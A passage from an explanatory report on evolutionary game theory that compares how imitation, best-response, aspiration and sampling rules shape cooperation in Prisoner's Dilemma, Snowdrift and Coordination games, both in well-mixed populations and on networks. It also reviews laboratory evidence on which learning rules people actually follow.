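Here every D_j has equal weight, so in a large population only the value at the midpoint, D(1/2), matters. Cooperation is more common than defection if D(1/2) is positive, which means R + S > T + P, the same condition as for aspiration rules. None of the three games meets this condition, so defection is more common in all of them.

| Game | D(1/3) | Lone cooperator's chance under weak selection, large population | D(1/2) | More common in the long run |
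|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | -1 | Below 1/N | -1 | Defection |
| Snowdrift | 0 | About 1/N | -1/2 | Defection |
| Coordination | -1 | Below 1/N | -1/2 | Defection (hare hunting) |

How much more common one outcome is than the other depends on β and N. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with β = 0.1, a population of 10 spends 23 per cent of the time at universal cooperation, while a population of 100 spends almost none. In the Coordination game with 100 people and β = 0.01, hare hunting prevails about 63 per cent of the time.

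In a finite population of N people, cooperation is on average more common than defection exactly when R(N - 2) + SN > TN + P(N - 2). *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (Antal, Nowak and Traulsen, 2008) proves this for a wide class of processes in which one person changes at a time, at any mutation rate and any strength of selection. The one-third rule, by contrast, requires weak selection.

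In a coordination game, the strategy that wins this comparison is called risk-dominant. It has the larger basin of attraction, and it is the better choice for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either strategy. In the running example, hare hunting is risk-dominant, although everyone would earn more if all hunted deer. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) traces the condition to Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, who derived it in 1993 for a population that follows payoffs exactly except for rare mistakes. Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion in the same year.

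They count the mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium. In a population of 30, everyone knows what the others did in the last round and chooses the best response to it, but errs with a small probability ε. If everyone hunts deer, ten people have to hunt hare by mistake in the same round before hare becomes the best choice for the remaining deer hunters. If everyone hunts hare, 21 people have to hunt deer by mistake. The chance of 21 simultaneous errors shrinks much faster than the chance of ten as ε approaches zero, so when ε is very small the population spends almost all its time hunting hare. Economists call a state stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends in it does not shrink to zero as ε does.

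The limit can take a very long time to reach. With ε = 1 per cent, ten simultaneous mistakes happen about once in four trillion rounds. Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, therefore separate the long run, when a population settles at an equilibrium that depends on where it started, from the "ultralong run", when random shocks have moved it between equilibria so often that its starting point no longer matters. If a group starts out hunting deer, the prediction that everyone will hunt hare may apply only in the ultralong run.

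### Copying after a single match

Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo reached the opposite conclusion in 1996. In their model, people copy the more successful strategy after a limited number of random matches, and the population ends up in the state that gives everyone a higher payoff. A simple version with 30 people shows why. In each round, everyone meets one random partner and then adopts the strategy whose users had the higher average payoff.

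Suppose everyone hunts hare and two people hunt deer by mistake. They meet each other with probability 1/29. Each then earns 5 while all the others earn 2, so the whole population hunts deer in the next round. If mistakes happen 1 per cent of the time, such a switch happens about once in 700 rounds.

Leaving universal deer hunting is harder. A hare hunter who meets a deer hunter earns 4, but deer hunters who meet each other earn 5. Hare hunting earns more on average only if enough deer hunters have earned nothing to bring their average below 4, which requires more than a sixth of the population to hunt hare by mistake. In a group of 30, at least six people have to make this mistake, and all of them have to meet deer hunters. The number of mistakes needed grows with the population, whereas two are enough to leave universal hare hunting in a population of any size.

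Copying alone doesn't produce this result. If the same 30 people copied the better strategy after everyone had played everyone else, two deer hunters would average 5/29, or about 0.17, against roughly 2 for the hare hunters, and their strategy would disappear:

| What people do each round | Mistakes needed to leave hare hunting | Mistakes needed to leave deer hunting |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best response to what others did | 21 | 10 |
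| Copy the higher average after everyone has met everyone | 22 | 10 |
| Copy the higher average after one random match each | 2 | 6 |

The outcome depends on how many matches people play before they compare payoffs. Binmore and Samuelson point out that Kandori, Mailath and Rob explicitly assume infinitely many matches in each period, so luck in matching averages out. If each person plays only one match, two deer hunters who happen to meet can make their strategy look better than it is. Under proportional imitation this luck cancels out, because only a few people reconsider at a time and they respond to individual payoffs in proportion to the difference between them. Here, everyone responds at once, and fully, to an average that may come from only two people.

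Binmore and Samuelson found another way to reach the higher-payoff state. Their "muddlers" give up a strategy when their average payoff plus a random shock falls short of an aspiration level, and then copy a random person. If the aspiration level is 4.5 and shocks are small, hare hunters are always dissatisfied, because they never average more than 4. Deer hunters are dissatisfied too until about nine tenths of the population hunts deer. Below that share, both strategies lose users at the same rate, so the number of deer hunters drifts at random. In a group of 30 that starts with just one, the number of deer hunters has about a 1 in 28 chance of drifting up to that share. Deer hunters then keep their strategy, while the dissatisfied hare hunters go on switching.

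One mistake is enough to start this process, so the group doesn't have to wait for many to happen at once. Binmore and Samuelson also find conditions under which muddlers select the risk-dominant state. In their model, the selected state depends on how payoffs translate into chances of giving up a strategy, which the payoff table alone doesn't determine.

### Copying the highest earner when payoffs differ

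In all these models, everyone has the same payoff table. If tables differ from person to person, copying can keep strategies changing forever in a finite population, even without mistakes. *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations* (Fu and Ramazi, 2020) studies people who play against the whole population and reconsider their strategies one at a time in random order. Each copies whoever earns most, even if that person has a quite different payoff table.

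Fu and Ramazi prove that the population always settles if each person has either Prisoner's Dilemma-type or Coordination-type payoffs, so it can fluctuate forever only if some people have Snowdrift-type payoffs. When everyone has the Snowdrift payoffs from the running example, the fluctuation is tiny. The two strategies earn the same when a third of the population shovels, so a population of 90 settles at exactly 30 shovellers, while a population of 100 keeps moving between 33 and 34.

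Larger swings in the number of cooperators need several payoff tables. In one of Fu and Ramazi's examples, 82 of 100 people have Snowdrift-type payoffs, divided among three tables, and the other 18 have Coordination payoffs. Starting from 35 cooperators, the population either settles at 15 or fluctuates forever between 37 and 63, depending on the order in which people reconsider.

This happens because the highest earner depends on who cooperates as well as how many do. When 50 people cooperate, the highest possible payoff goes to defectors in a group of five people with the same table. As long as at least one of the five defects, everyone who reconsiders copies defection. If all five happen to cooperate, the next highest payoff goes to defectors in a group of 13. Once all 13 cooperate too, the highest earner is a cooperator, and the number of cooperators rises. It falls again when someone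 in either group reconsiders while a defector is the highest earner.

Such coincidences become rare in large groups. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026), in *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics*, prove that with two strategies the swings in the cooperator share shrink to zero as the population grows, if the proportions of the payoff types stay the same. They also simulated six types in populations of 40 to 320 people, with 100 runs for each size. Each time the population doubled, the gap between the highest and lowest cooperator shares late in the runs narrowed around the predicted value of 51 per cent. Simulations with ten types and up to 1,048 people showed the same pattern.

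In a large population, every type normally includes both cooperators and defectors, so the total share of cooperators is enough to determine who earns most. With Fu and Ramazi's payoffs and proportions, that share would settle at about 37.5 per cent from any start below about 91 per cent in which every type includes both. From a higher start, everyone would end up cooperating. The wide range from 37 to 63 per cent exists only because all members of a group of five can easily make the same choice.

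Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026, *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators*) prove that the swings also vanish when the imitators share the population with people who choose their own best response, including some who gain from doing what is common and others who gain from doing what is rare. Both proofs cover two strategies and populations that mix at random. Whether swings also disappear in large populations with more than two strategies is an open question.

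## Networks and separate roles

Under Premise 1, everyone belongs to one large population and can meet anyone in it. Many encounters are more restricted. A house buyer bargains with sellers, not other buyers, and most people deal repeatedly with the same few neighbours. Separate roles mainly change the Snowdrift game. A network of neighbours can change all three games, but the direction of the change depends on the learning rule.

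### Two roles on the blocked road

Suppose every meeting at the snowdrift pairs a driver going uphill with one going downhill, and each driver always travels in the same direction. Uphill drivers then meet only downhill drivers. They also copy only other uphill drivers, who are in the same situation. Let x be the share of uphill drivers who shovel and y the share of downhill drivers who do. An uphill driver's payoff depends on what downhill drivers do, so shovelling earns 1 - 3y more than waiting. The replicator equation becomes two equations:

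dx/dt = x(1 - x)(1 - 3y)

dy/dt = y(1 - y)(1 - 3x)

The old mix, x = y = 1/3, is still a rest point. But if slightly more uphill drivers shovel, waiting becomes the better strategy for downhill drivers. As downhill drivers stop shovelling, uphill drivers gain even more from shovelling. In a single population, extra shovellers would restore the mix by making shovelling less attractive to everyone, themselves included.

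The logarithm of the odds x/(1 - x) changes at the rate 1 - 3y, and the logarithm of y/(1 - y) at the rate 1 - 3x, so their difference changes at the rate 3(x - y). The role that starts with the larger share of shovellers therefore increases its lead until everyone in that role shovels and nobody in the other does. Only populations that start with exactly equal shares reach the mix. The mix is thus a saddle, a rest point that attracts from some directions and repels in others. Close to it, any gap between the two shares doubles about once per unit of time.

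In the one-sided outcome, the side that shovels earns 1 and the side that waits earns 5. The average of 3 is the same as if everyone shovelled and higher than the 5/3 average in the mixed equilibrium, but the shovellers earn less than that 5/3.

A single population can reach the same outcome if players can see which role they are in and act on it. Maynard Smith's example was an animal that fights if it arrived first at a resource and retreats if it arrived second, a strategy he called "bourgeois".

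The other two games keep their stable outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 1 more whatever the other role does, so both roles end up defecting. In the Coordination game, both roles end up hunting deer or both hunting hare. The tipping point becomes the curve x + y = x² + xy + y², where x and y are the shares of each role that hunt deer. If 90 per cent of one role hunts deer at the start, about 36 per cent of the other is enough for everyone to end up hunting deer.

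### Small samples can bring the mix back

Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2022), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, start from the known result that in a Hawk-Dove game with two roles, every rule under which the higher-payoff strategy spreads leads to a one-sided outcome from almost any starting point. They doubt that this fits house sales, where it would mean that one side always insists on its price and the other always gives in. From casual observation, they report that buyers and sellers tend to split the gains fairly equally and that bargaining often fails.

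The paper then considers people who rely on small samples instead. Suppose almost all uphill drivers shovel and almost all downhill drivers wait. Each driver tries shovelling twice and waiting twice against drivers in the other role, then keeps whichever earned more.

- An uphill driver usually earns 2 from two attempts at shovelling and 0 from two attempts at waiting. If one waiting attempt happens to meet a rare downhill shoveller, waiting earns 5, and the driver starts to wait.
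- A downhill driver usually earns 10 from waiting twice and 6 from shovelling twice. If one waiting attempt happens to meet a rare uphill driver who also waits, waiting earns only 5, and the driver starts to shovel.

Each driver who reconsiders has two chances to meet someone in the other role who uses the rare behaviour. The share of reconsidering drivers who switch to the rare behaviour is therefore about twice the share who already use it in the other role, so it spreads in both roles. The one-sided outcomes, in which one role shovels and the other does not, are unstable. From any other start, the population moves to about 42 per cent shovellers in both roles, where the average payoff is about 2, compared with 3 in a one-sided outcome.

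When drivers try each strategy three times, a downhill driver who has one unlucky attempt at waiting still earns a total of 10 from waiting, compared with 9 from shovelling. The driver keeps waiting, so the one-sided outcomes are stable again. The mix is also stable, and the starting shares determine which outcome results.

The result is different if drivers know the payoffs and watch what a few people in the other role do. Arigapudi and colleagues prove that if everyone watches the same number of people, and at least two, almost every starting point leads to a one-sided outcome. This happens because, as in the single-population Coordination game, people who reconsider respond so strongly to a small change in the other role's behavior that the deviation from the mix grows.

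Unequal sample sizes can again weaken this response and make the mix stable. In one example with payoffs R = 1, S = 0.05, T = 1.95 and P = 0, 30 per cent of people watch two others and the rest watch 50. About 88 per cent of starting points then lead to the mix.

Outcomes were computed for 360 combinations of payoffs and sample sizes under each rule. When people watched behaviour, 90 per cent of the combinations led to a one-sided outcome. When people compared trial payoffs, about half led to a one-sided outcome and about 40 per cent led to an equal mix in both roles. These percentages depend on which combinations were tested, so they don't measure how often real markets would settle on either outcome.

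### A block of nine cooperators

Now return to a single role, but let people meet and copy only their neighbours on a network. Put everyone on a square of a large grid, where they play with each of the eight surrounding people and add up the eight payoffs. Suppose that nine cooperators form a three-by-three block and everyone around them defects. The cooperator in the centre has eight cooperating neighbours, one in the middle of a side has five, and one at a corner has three. A defector facing the middle of a side has three. They earn:

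| Game | Centre of the block | Middle of a side | Corner | Defector facing the middle of a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 24 | 15 | 9 | 17 |
| Snowdrift | 24 | 18 | 14 | 15 |
| Coordination | 40 | 25 | 15 | 22 |

Under the rule "copy the best neighbour", people adopt the strategy of the highest earner among themselves and their eight neighbours. All nine cooperators keep cooperating, because each is, or stands next to, the central cooperator, who earns the most. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the defectors around the block keep defecting, because none has a cooperating neighbour who earns more than the highest-earning defector nearby, so the block neither grows nor shrinks. A well-mixed population could not sustain this cooperation, because defectors there would meet cooperators as often as cooperators do.

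The block grows in the other two games. In the Snowdrift game, a waiting driver who earns 15 sees a shoveller who earns 18, and after one round the block has 25 shovellers. But growth can stop when shovellers enclose a group of waiting drivers. A waiting driver at the corner of such a group has five shovelling neighbours and earns 25, while a shoveller can earn at most 24, so waiting spreads from the corners.

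With proportional imitation, the same block breaks up in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two totals can differ by up to 32, so the chance of copying a neighbour with a higher total is now the difference divided by 32. A cooperator at a corner has five defecting neighbours, all of whom earn more, and defects with a probability of about 11 per cent per round. The only defectors who might join the block earn 14 and are next to a cooperator who earns 15, and each switches with a probability of about 0.4 per cent.

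### Three rules on the same grid

The Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid became famous through a 1992 paper by Martin Nowak and Robert May, in which cooperators survived in clusters. For years, researchers took this as a general benefit of spatial structure. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, tested the idea by simulating 10,000 people with 1,681 different payoff tables, 100 times each. The tables covered all three games, and people had four, six or eight neighbours. As a comparison, they ran the same rules on random networks where everyone had the same number of neighbours but the links followed no spatial pattern. They later added best response and discussed all the results together in the 2009 review:

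| Rule, with eight neighbours | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the best neighbour | More cooperation for some payoffs | More cooperation for most payoffs | Almost full cooperation |
| Proportional imitation | Almost no effect | Less cooperation | Much more cooperation |
| Best response | No effect | Almost no effect | No effect if half cooperate at the start |

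The effects in the first two rows depend on clustering, the chance that two neighbours of the same person are also neighbours of each other. Clustering is zero on grids with four neighbours, 0.4 with six and about 0.43 with eight. With four neighbours, grids and random networks gave similar results. Earlier researchers disagreed on whether spatial arrangement matters because some had used four neighbours and found no effect, while others had used eight and found one.

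Clustering helps cooperation spread because a new cooperator is probably linked to the cooperating neighbours of the person they copied. Without clustering, they would know only the person they copied. The extra links to cooperators let them earn more and convert others, so the share of cooperators that people see around them can be higher than the share in the whole population.

In the Coordination game, deer hunting can spread from a few places where the local share of deer hunters exceeds the tipping point, even if the overall share is below it. Roca and colleagues show this in a game with R = 1, S = -0.65, T = 0.65 and P = 0, where the tipping point in a well-mixed population is 65 per cent. On a grid with eight neighbours and proportional imitation, a population that started with half cooperating ended with everyone cooperating. This report's example of the Coordination game, rescaled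 so that R = 1 and P = 0, has S = -0.67 and T = 0.67, so it is almost the same game.

In the Snowdrift game, the higher local share of shovellers reduces cooperation. Copying between the two strategies balances when the local share is about 1/3, so the overall share is below that. Clusters of shovellers also raise the payoffs of the waiting drivers next to them, which breaks the clusters up.

Copying the best neighbour is deterministic, unlike proportional imitation. Along a straight border between cooperators and defectors, each border cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and each border defector has three, so the border moves towards the defectors if 5R + 3S is greater than 3T + 5P. In the running games, these payoffs are 15 and 17 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 18 and 15 in Snowdrift, and 25 and 22 in Coordination, so cooperators advance in the last two games but not in the first. Where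 they advance, one small block of cooperators can be enough to start the spread, so the outcome hardly depends on the initial share. If a third of 10,000 people hunt deer and are placed at random, the grid contains about 27 two-by-three blocks of deer hunters on average, and a block of that size can grow.

Under best response, people look only at how many of their neighbours cooperate. In the running Coordination game, a deer hunter on a straight border sees five deer hunters among eight neighbours, or 62.5 per cent. That is below the tipping point of 67 per cent, so hare hunting spreads. If people copy their best neighbour instead, deer hunting spreads. Under best response, deer hunting advances along a straight border only if the tipping point is below 3/8, and hare hunting only if it is above 5/8. This matches the one exception Roca and colleagues found when they showed that grids generally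 had no effect. In Coordination games, grids helped cooperation when less than half the population cooperated at the start and hindered it when more than half did.

*Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) also shows that a mixture of two rules can produce more cooperation than either rule alone. Each person usually copies the best neighbour but sometimes uses proportional imitation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with S = -0.7 and T = 1.1, either rule alone led to universal defection, but a wide range of mixtures led to almost full cooperation. Copying the best neighbour leaves straight borders between cooperators and defectors frozen in this game. Proportional imitation occasionally makes the borders uneven, and defectors at the uneven spots then see cooperators who earn more. Cooperators advance if 2T - S is less than 3. The running Prisoner's Dilemma, rescaled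 in the same way, gives 3.5, so this mechanism would not restore cooperation there.

Roca and colleagues conclude that the benefit of spatial structure in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the learning rule, while its benefit in Coordination games holds across the imitation rules they tried. They doubt that general laws about games on networks exist, and recommend closely modelling the game, learning rule and network of each practical problem.

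### Does space help or hurt in the Snowdrift game?

Hauert and Doebeli reported in 2004 that spatial structure often reduces cooperation in the Snowdrift game, although this game favours cooperators more than the Prisoner's Dilemma does. They used a grid with eight neighbours, proportional imitation, and payoffs of R = 1, S = 2 - T and P = 0, with T between 1 and 2. Compared with a well-mixed population, cooperation was slightly higher when T was low and lower otherwise. They argued that the game's payoffs prevent clusters of cooperators from forming and growing.

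Killingback and Doebeli found in 1996 that space promotes cooperation in the Hawk-Dove game, which is equivalent to Snowdrift. Roca and colleagues also objected to the idea that the type of game decides whether clusters form. Nowak and May's payoffs lie right next to the boundary between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift. If the type of game were decisive, the behaviour of clusters would have to change abruptly at this boundary, but neither the payoffs nor the equilibria do.

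The studies differed in their learning rule. Nowak and May, and Killingback and Doebeli, let people copy the neighbour with the highest payoff. When Roca and colleagues applied both this rule and proportional imitation to each game, the two games gave similar results. Under either rule, spatial structure helped cooperation at low T and hurt it at high T, but the switch came at T ≈ 1.7 when people copied the best neighbour and at T ≈ 1.15 under proportional imitation.

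Dividing the running Snowdrift game's payoffs by 3 gives T = 5/3 (about 1.67) and S = 1/3, which puts the game in Hauert and Doebeli's family. This T lies between the two switching points, so space raises the share of shovellers above 1/3 if people copy their best neighbour and lowers it if they use proportional imitation. In 2005 Sysi-Aho and co-workers found that under best response, space also raised cooperation for some values of T and lowered it for others, but in roughly the opposite ranges to Hauert and Doebeli's.

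An earlier survey by Hauert claimed that the effect of grids hardly depends on the learning rule, but it compared grids only with a well-mixed population. Roca and colleagues point out that this comparison can't separate the effect of spatial arrangement from the effect of having few, fixed neighbours, so they added random networks. They also found that the survey's simulations of rules that involve chance stopped after 48 rounds, although populations of that size need well over 1,000 to settle.

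Whether players update their strategies all at once or one at a time matters less than an early result suggested. In 1993, Huberman and Glance showed that cooperation in one of Nowak and May's games disappeared when players updated one at a time. Roca and colleagues found almost no difference between the two kinds of timing under proportional imitation. When players copied the best neighbour, timing mattered mainly in Snowdrift games with T above about 1.67 and S below about 0.3, a region right next to the running game.

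### What can be proved on a ring

Most results for networks come from simulations, because a grid has too many possible arrangements to analyse one by one. *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj, 2011) proves results for two extreme cases in which everyone uses proportional imitation and reconsiders at the same time. In the first, people stand in a ring and play only with the two people next to them, and in the second, everyone plays with everyone else.

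On the ring, a cooperator at the end of a long row of cooperators earns R + S, and the neighboring defector, at the end of a row of defectors, earns T + P. If T + P is larger, defectors never have a reason to copy cooperators, so rows of cooperators can only shrink. Cooper and colleagues prove that everyone then ends up defecting, after a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically with the population size.

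All three example games meet this condition, with 5 against 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 5 against 4 in Snowdrift and 6 against 5 in Coordination. Even the Snowdrift game therefore ends with everyone waiting and earning nothing. In a long row of shovellers, one driver switches to waiting about every ten rounds.

If R + S is larger than T + P, a ring can do better than a well-mixed population. With a total labour cost of 2 instead of 4, R + S is 7 and T + P is 5. A large ring with a random start then almost certainly ends with everyone shovelling, whereas three quarters of a well-mixed population do.

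Other rules on the same ring are simple enough to work out by hand. Under best response, with people reconsidering one at a time, drivers shovel only if neither neighbour does. The population settles when each shoveller stands between two waiting drivers and each waiting driver has a shoveller on at least one side:

| Rule on a ring | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
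| Proportional imitation | Everyone defects | Everyone waits | Everyone hunts hare |
| Copy the best neighbour | Long rows of cooperators survive | Long rows of shovellers survive | Long rows of deer hunters survive |
| Best response | Everyone defects | Between a third and a half shovel | Everyone hunts hare once two people next to each other do |

When everyone plays with everyone else, the proven results match the predictions of the replicator equation. The Snowdrift mix again lasts for a time that grows exponentially with population size, and in exceptional cases it lasts forever.

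### People with many neighbours

Everyone on the ring and the grids has the same number of neighbours, but on a scale-free network a few people have very many. Roca and colleagues report that scale-free networks raise cooperation in Snowdrift games under several imitation rules. A shoveller with 50 waiting neighbours earns 50, while a neighbour with four links earns at most 20 from waiting. The neighbours therefore copy the shoveller, whose payoff then rises further. A well-connected driver who waits may earn a lot at first, but loses that income as the neighbours start waiting too.

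The argument holds only when S is positive, so it doesn't apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coordination game. Gains in cooperation were smaller in these games and depended on the learning rule. In the Coordination game, copying the best neighbour reduced cooperation as the network became more uneven. Under best response, the network again had almost no effect.

On uneven networks, adding the same amount to every payoff can change the outcome, because people with more neighbours receive it more often. In this report's Prisoner's Dilemma, P is 1, so a defector with 50 defecting neighbours earns 50 and looks successful. With P = 0, the same person would earn nothing.

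### Whose payoffs people look at

If payoffs have only a weak influence on copying, formulas can replace simulations. Ohtsuki and Nowak studied large random networks where everyone has k neighbours, with k at least 3. They found that such a network acts like a well-mixed population in which S is higher, and T lower, by the same amount, which depends on the rule. In a well-mixed population, cooperation is more common than defection in the long run if R + S > T + P, and using their adjusted payoffs in this condition gives:

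| Whose payoffs the reviser compares | Cooperation is more common if | Running games that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Their own and one neighbour's | R + S > T + P | None |
| Their own and all neighbours' | (k + 3)(R - P) > (k + 1)(T - S) | Snowdrift and Coordination, with 3 or 4 neighbours |
| All neighbours', but not their own | (k + 1)(R - P) > (k - 1)(T - S) | Snowdrift and Coordination, with 3 to 6 neighbours |

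A network does not change which strategy is more common if people compare themselves with one neighbour, but it can favour cooperation if they choose among several. The results are the same for the Snowdrift and Coordination games because R - P is 3 and T - S is 4 in both. When payoffs matter strongly, however, a grid can push these two games in opposite directions.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks*, extend this approach to networks of groups. Each person belongs to several groups and plays a game with all members of each. To reconsider, a person picks s of these groups, looks at q members in each, and copies one of them, with a somewhat higher chance for those who earn more. When everyone belongs to the same number of equally large groups, the effect of the rule depends on a single number, which they call information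 diversity. This is the chance that two of the people consulted come from different groups:

(sq - q)/(sq - 1)

Whether cooperation succeeds depends partly on whom people consult. Lin and colleagues capture this in a single value and prove that cooperation succeeds in a wider range of games when the value is higher. It is 0 when people consult members of a single group, 2/3 when they consult two people in each of two groups, and 1, the maximum, when they consult one person in each of two or more groups. The value falls if people also take their own payoff into account.

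Suppose people play a public goods game with multiplier r, and each person belongs to six groups of four. Each unit contributed to a group returns r/4 to the contributor. If people consult members of only one group, contributing is favoured only when r exceeds 4, which means contributors get back more than they put in. If they consult one person in each of several groups, contributing is favoured when r exceeds about 3.37.

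The framework is also relevant to the Snowdrift dispute. Lin and colleagues compared their networks with a population in which every possible set of four people forms a group, which is equivalent to a well-mixed population. In a Snowdrift game for four drivers who share the labour, networks made shovelling harder to sustain than in the well-mixed population when information diversity was low, but the same networks could make it easier when diversity was high.

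The proofs assume that payoffs matter little. In simulations of networks with unequal group sizes, the benefit needed for shovelling to succeed fell by 13.3 per cent when people consulted two members in each of two groups instead of in just one group. The ranking of rules also held when payoffs mattered ten times as much, but the simulations did not include rules that respond to payoffs as strongly as copying the best neighbour does.

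## Which rules people use in experiments

Predicting what real people will do in the three games requires knowing which learning rule they follow. Experimenters study this by paying people to play the games. Most of them report how many participants cooperate, but that number rarely identifies the rule, because several rules can produce it. Suppose, for example, that 60 per cent of a large population cooperates at first. With the running payoffs, the population ends up as follows:

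| Rule | Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperators | Snowdrift: shovellers | Coordination: deer hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Best response | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Best response to two observed people | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Imitate if better | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Two trials of each strategy | 28% | 42% | 29% |
| Do what most of three people do | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep a strategy that earned at least 2.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

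Universal defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is consistent with four of these seven rules. Results from all three games would distinguish every pair of rules except proportional imitation and best response, which differ mainly in speed. But most experiments study only the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in most of those a sizeable minority of players keeps cooperating.

### Cooperation between strangers

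*Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) combines 96 Prisoner's Dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. The studies include 29 laboratory sessions, from 16 papers, in which people played with strangers. On average, 37 per cent cooperated.

Arigapudi and colleagues point out that payoff sampling comes close to this figure with no adjustable parameters once the number of trials is fixed. The logit rule can also match it, but only if its sensitivity to payoffs is set to suit the game (β = 0.53 in the running example). An aspiration rule with a sharp standard of 3.5 gives 38 per cent.

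Social preferences could explain cooperation without any learning. In the running game, a person who cooperates gives up 1 and the partner gains 3. Anyone who values the partner's earnings more than a third as much as their own therefore prefers to cooperate, whatever the partner does. If 37 per cent of people have this preference, 37 per cent cooperate. Arigapudi and colleagues discuss two more specific theories, one in which people dislike unequal earnings and another in which they repay kindness.

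Since all these accounts can produce 37 per cent, Arigapudi and colleagues compare how cooperation should respond to g, the relative gain from defecting against a cooperator, and l, the relative loss from cooperating with a defector:

| Explanation | Cooperation when g rises | Cooperation when l rises |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff sampling, two or three trials | Changes little | Falls |
| Logit choice | Falls | Falls |
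| Social preferences | Falls | Could rise or fall |

In Mengel's data on games between strangers, cooperation falls as l rises but does not depend on g, which favours payoff sampling. However, cooperation averaged 37 per cent, while payoff sampling predicts none in at least half of the 29 sessions. The median l was 1, and when l is 1 or more, payoff sampling leads everyone to defect if people try each strategy two or three times and toss a coin when the average payoffs are equal.

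The estimated effect of risk, measured as (P - S)/P, also depends on which games are included. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) repeated Mengel's analysis of 73 games between strangers. Some of these games had P = S, and in others two players would earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating. When the researchers kept only the 36 games that met the usual conditions, the estimate shrank from -0.255 to -0.045 and was no longer significant. With about half the games removed, the test was also less able to detect an effect.

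They then ran their own experiments, with 1,993 participants in total. The two main ones used eight games that varied risk, temptation and the gain from mutual cooperation independently. In the first, 162 students and 160 online workers were asked to play all eight games. In the second, 1,609 online workers each played only one.

Cooperation ranged from 28 to 49 per cent among the students and from 40 to 64 per cent among the online workers. In both experiments it rose with the gain from mutual cooperation, and risk had no significant effect. Temptation lowered cooperation only when people played all eight games. Likewise, in the first experiment cooperation generally fell as g rose and did not respond significantly to l, the opposite of what payoff sampling implies. Social preferences fit this pattern best, but in the second experiment even the effect of g was weak.

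Payoff sampling also predicts the wrong level of cooperation. In four of the eight games, l is 2.2 or 3.6, so payoff sampling with two or more trials should lead everyone to defect. In the second experiment, 47 to 56 per cent of people cooperated in these games, not much less than the 53 to 64 per cent in the other four.

Neither experiment tested learning directly, though, because participants received no feedback between games and had no trials to learn from. Payoff sampling could describe their choices only as a habit they had acquired elsewhere. Arigapudi and colleagues suggest that their model might fit better in a "black box" experiment, where people don't know the payoff table and see only what they earn. Recording each person's trials in such an experiment would show whether people choose the strategy with the higher average payoff.

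Cooperation in the first experiment fell from game to game, although participants never learned what anyone else had chosen or earned. A decline over time is therefore not enough to show that people copy well-paid defectors.

Gächter and colleagues also asked participants how likely the other person was to cooperate. Those who thought it more likely cooperated more often, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.48. Best response can't explain this, since defecting earns more whatever the other person does. Some people may be willing to cooperate if they expect the other person to, while others may assume that strangers will behave as they do.

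### Copying and exploring on a grid

*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment on how people learn from others. In it, 400 biology students played in 25 groups of 16, with the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout this report in units of ten euro cents. Each student had four neighbours on a 4 × 4 grid whose opposite edges were joined. Students made one choice per round, which applied to all four neighbours, and then saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned. The neighbours stayed the same for all 25 rounds in 15 of the groups and changed every round in the other ten.

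Cooperation started at about 70 per cent both in the 15 groups with fixed neighbours and in the groups without them, and it declined in both, with no significant difference. If fixed neighbours had helped cooperators form clusters, cooperation should have lasted longer in the 15 groups, but Traulsen and colleagues found no stable clusters.

The analysis focused mainly on 5,760 decisions by people with fixed neighbours. At first, 62 per cent of these decisions matched the rule "copy the best neighbour". The share that did not match fell by about 4 per cent of its value each round, from 38 per cent to about 15 per cent by round 25. A simulation in which people copied their best neighbour but chose at random at this declining rate reproduced the average level of cooperation.

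The clearest evidence of exploration came from people whose four neighbours had all made the same choice as they had, leaving them no different strategy to copy. Cooperators in this position still switched 28 per cent of the time, and defectors 25 per cent. These rates are far higher than most models assume, and high enough to explain why clusters did not last.

The switches may not have been random. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators gains by defecting, and a defector surrounded by defectors earns only 0.40 euros and may be dissatisfied. If dissatisfaction were the main cause, defectors should have switched much more often than cooperators, who earned 1.20 euros. The two rates were almost equal, but the cooperators' rate is based on only 45 decisions, compared with 1,400 for defectors. Varying P between groups would be a better test, because it changes the payoff for mutual defection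 without giving anyone a new neighbour to copy.

When neighbours did differ, people were more likely to switch the more the other strategy had earned. A Fermi curve fitted the data with a β of 1.20, so people responded to payoffs but did not always copy the neighbour who had earned more. Separate curves for cooperators and defectors show that defectors held on to their strategy more firmly. At equal payoffs, the fitted chance of switching is about 53 per cent for cooperators and 31 per cent for defectors. Proportional imitation and pairwise comparison cannot produce this difference, because under both rules only the payoffs matter.

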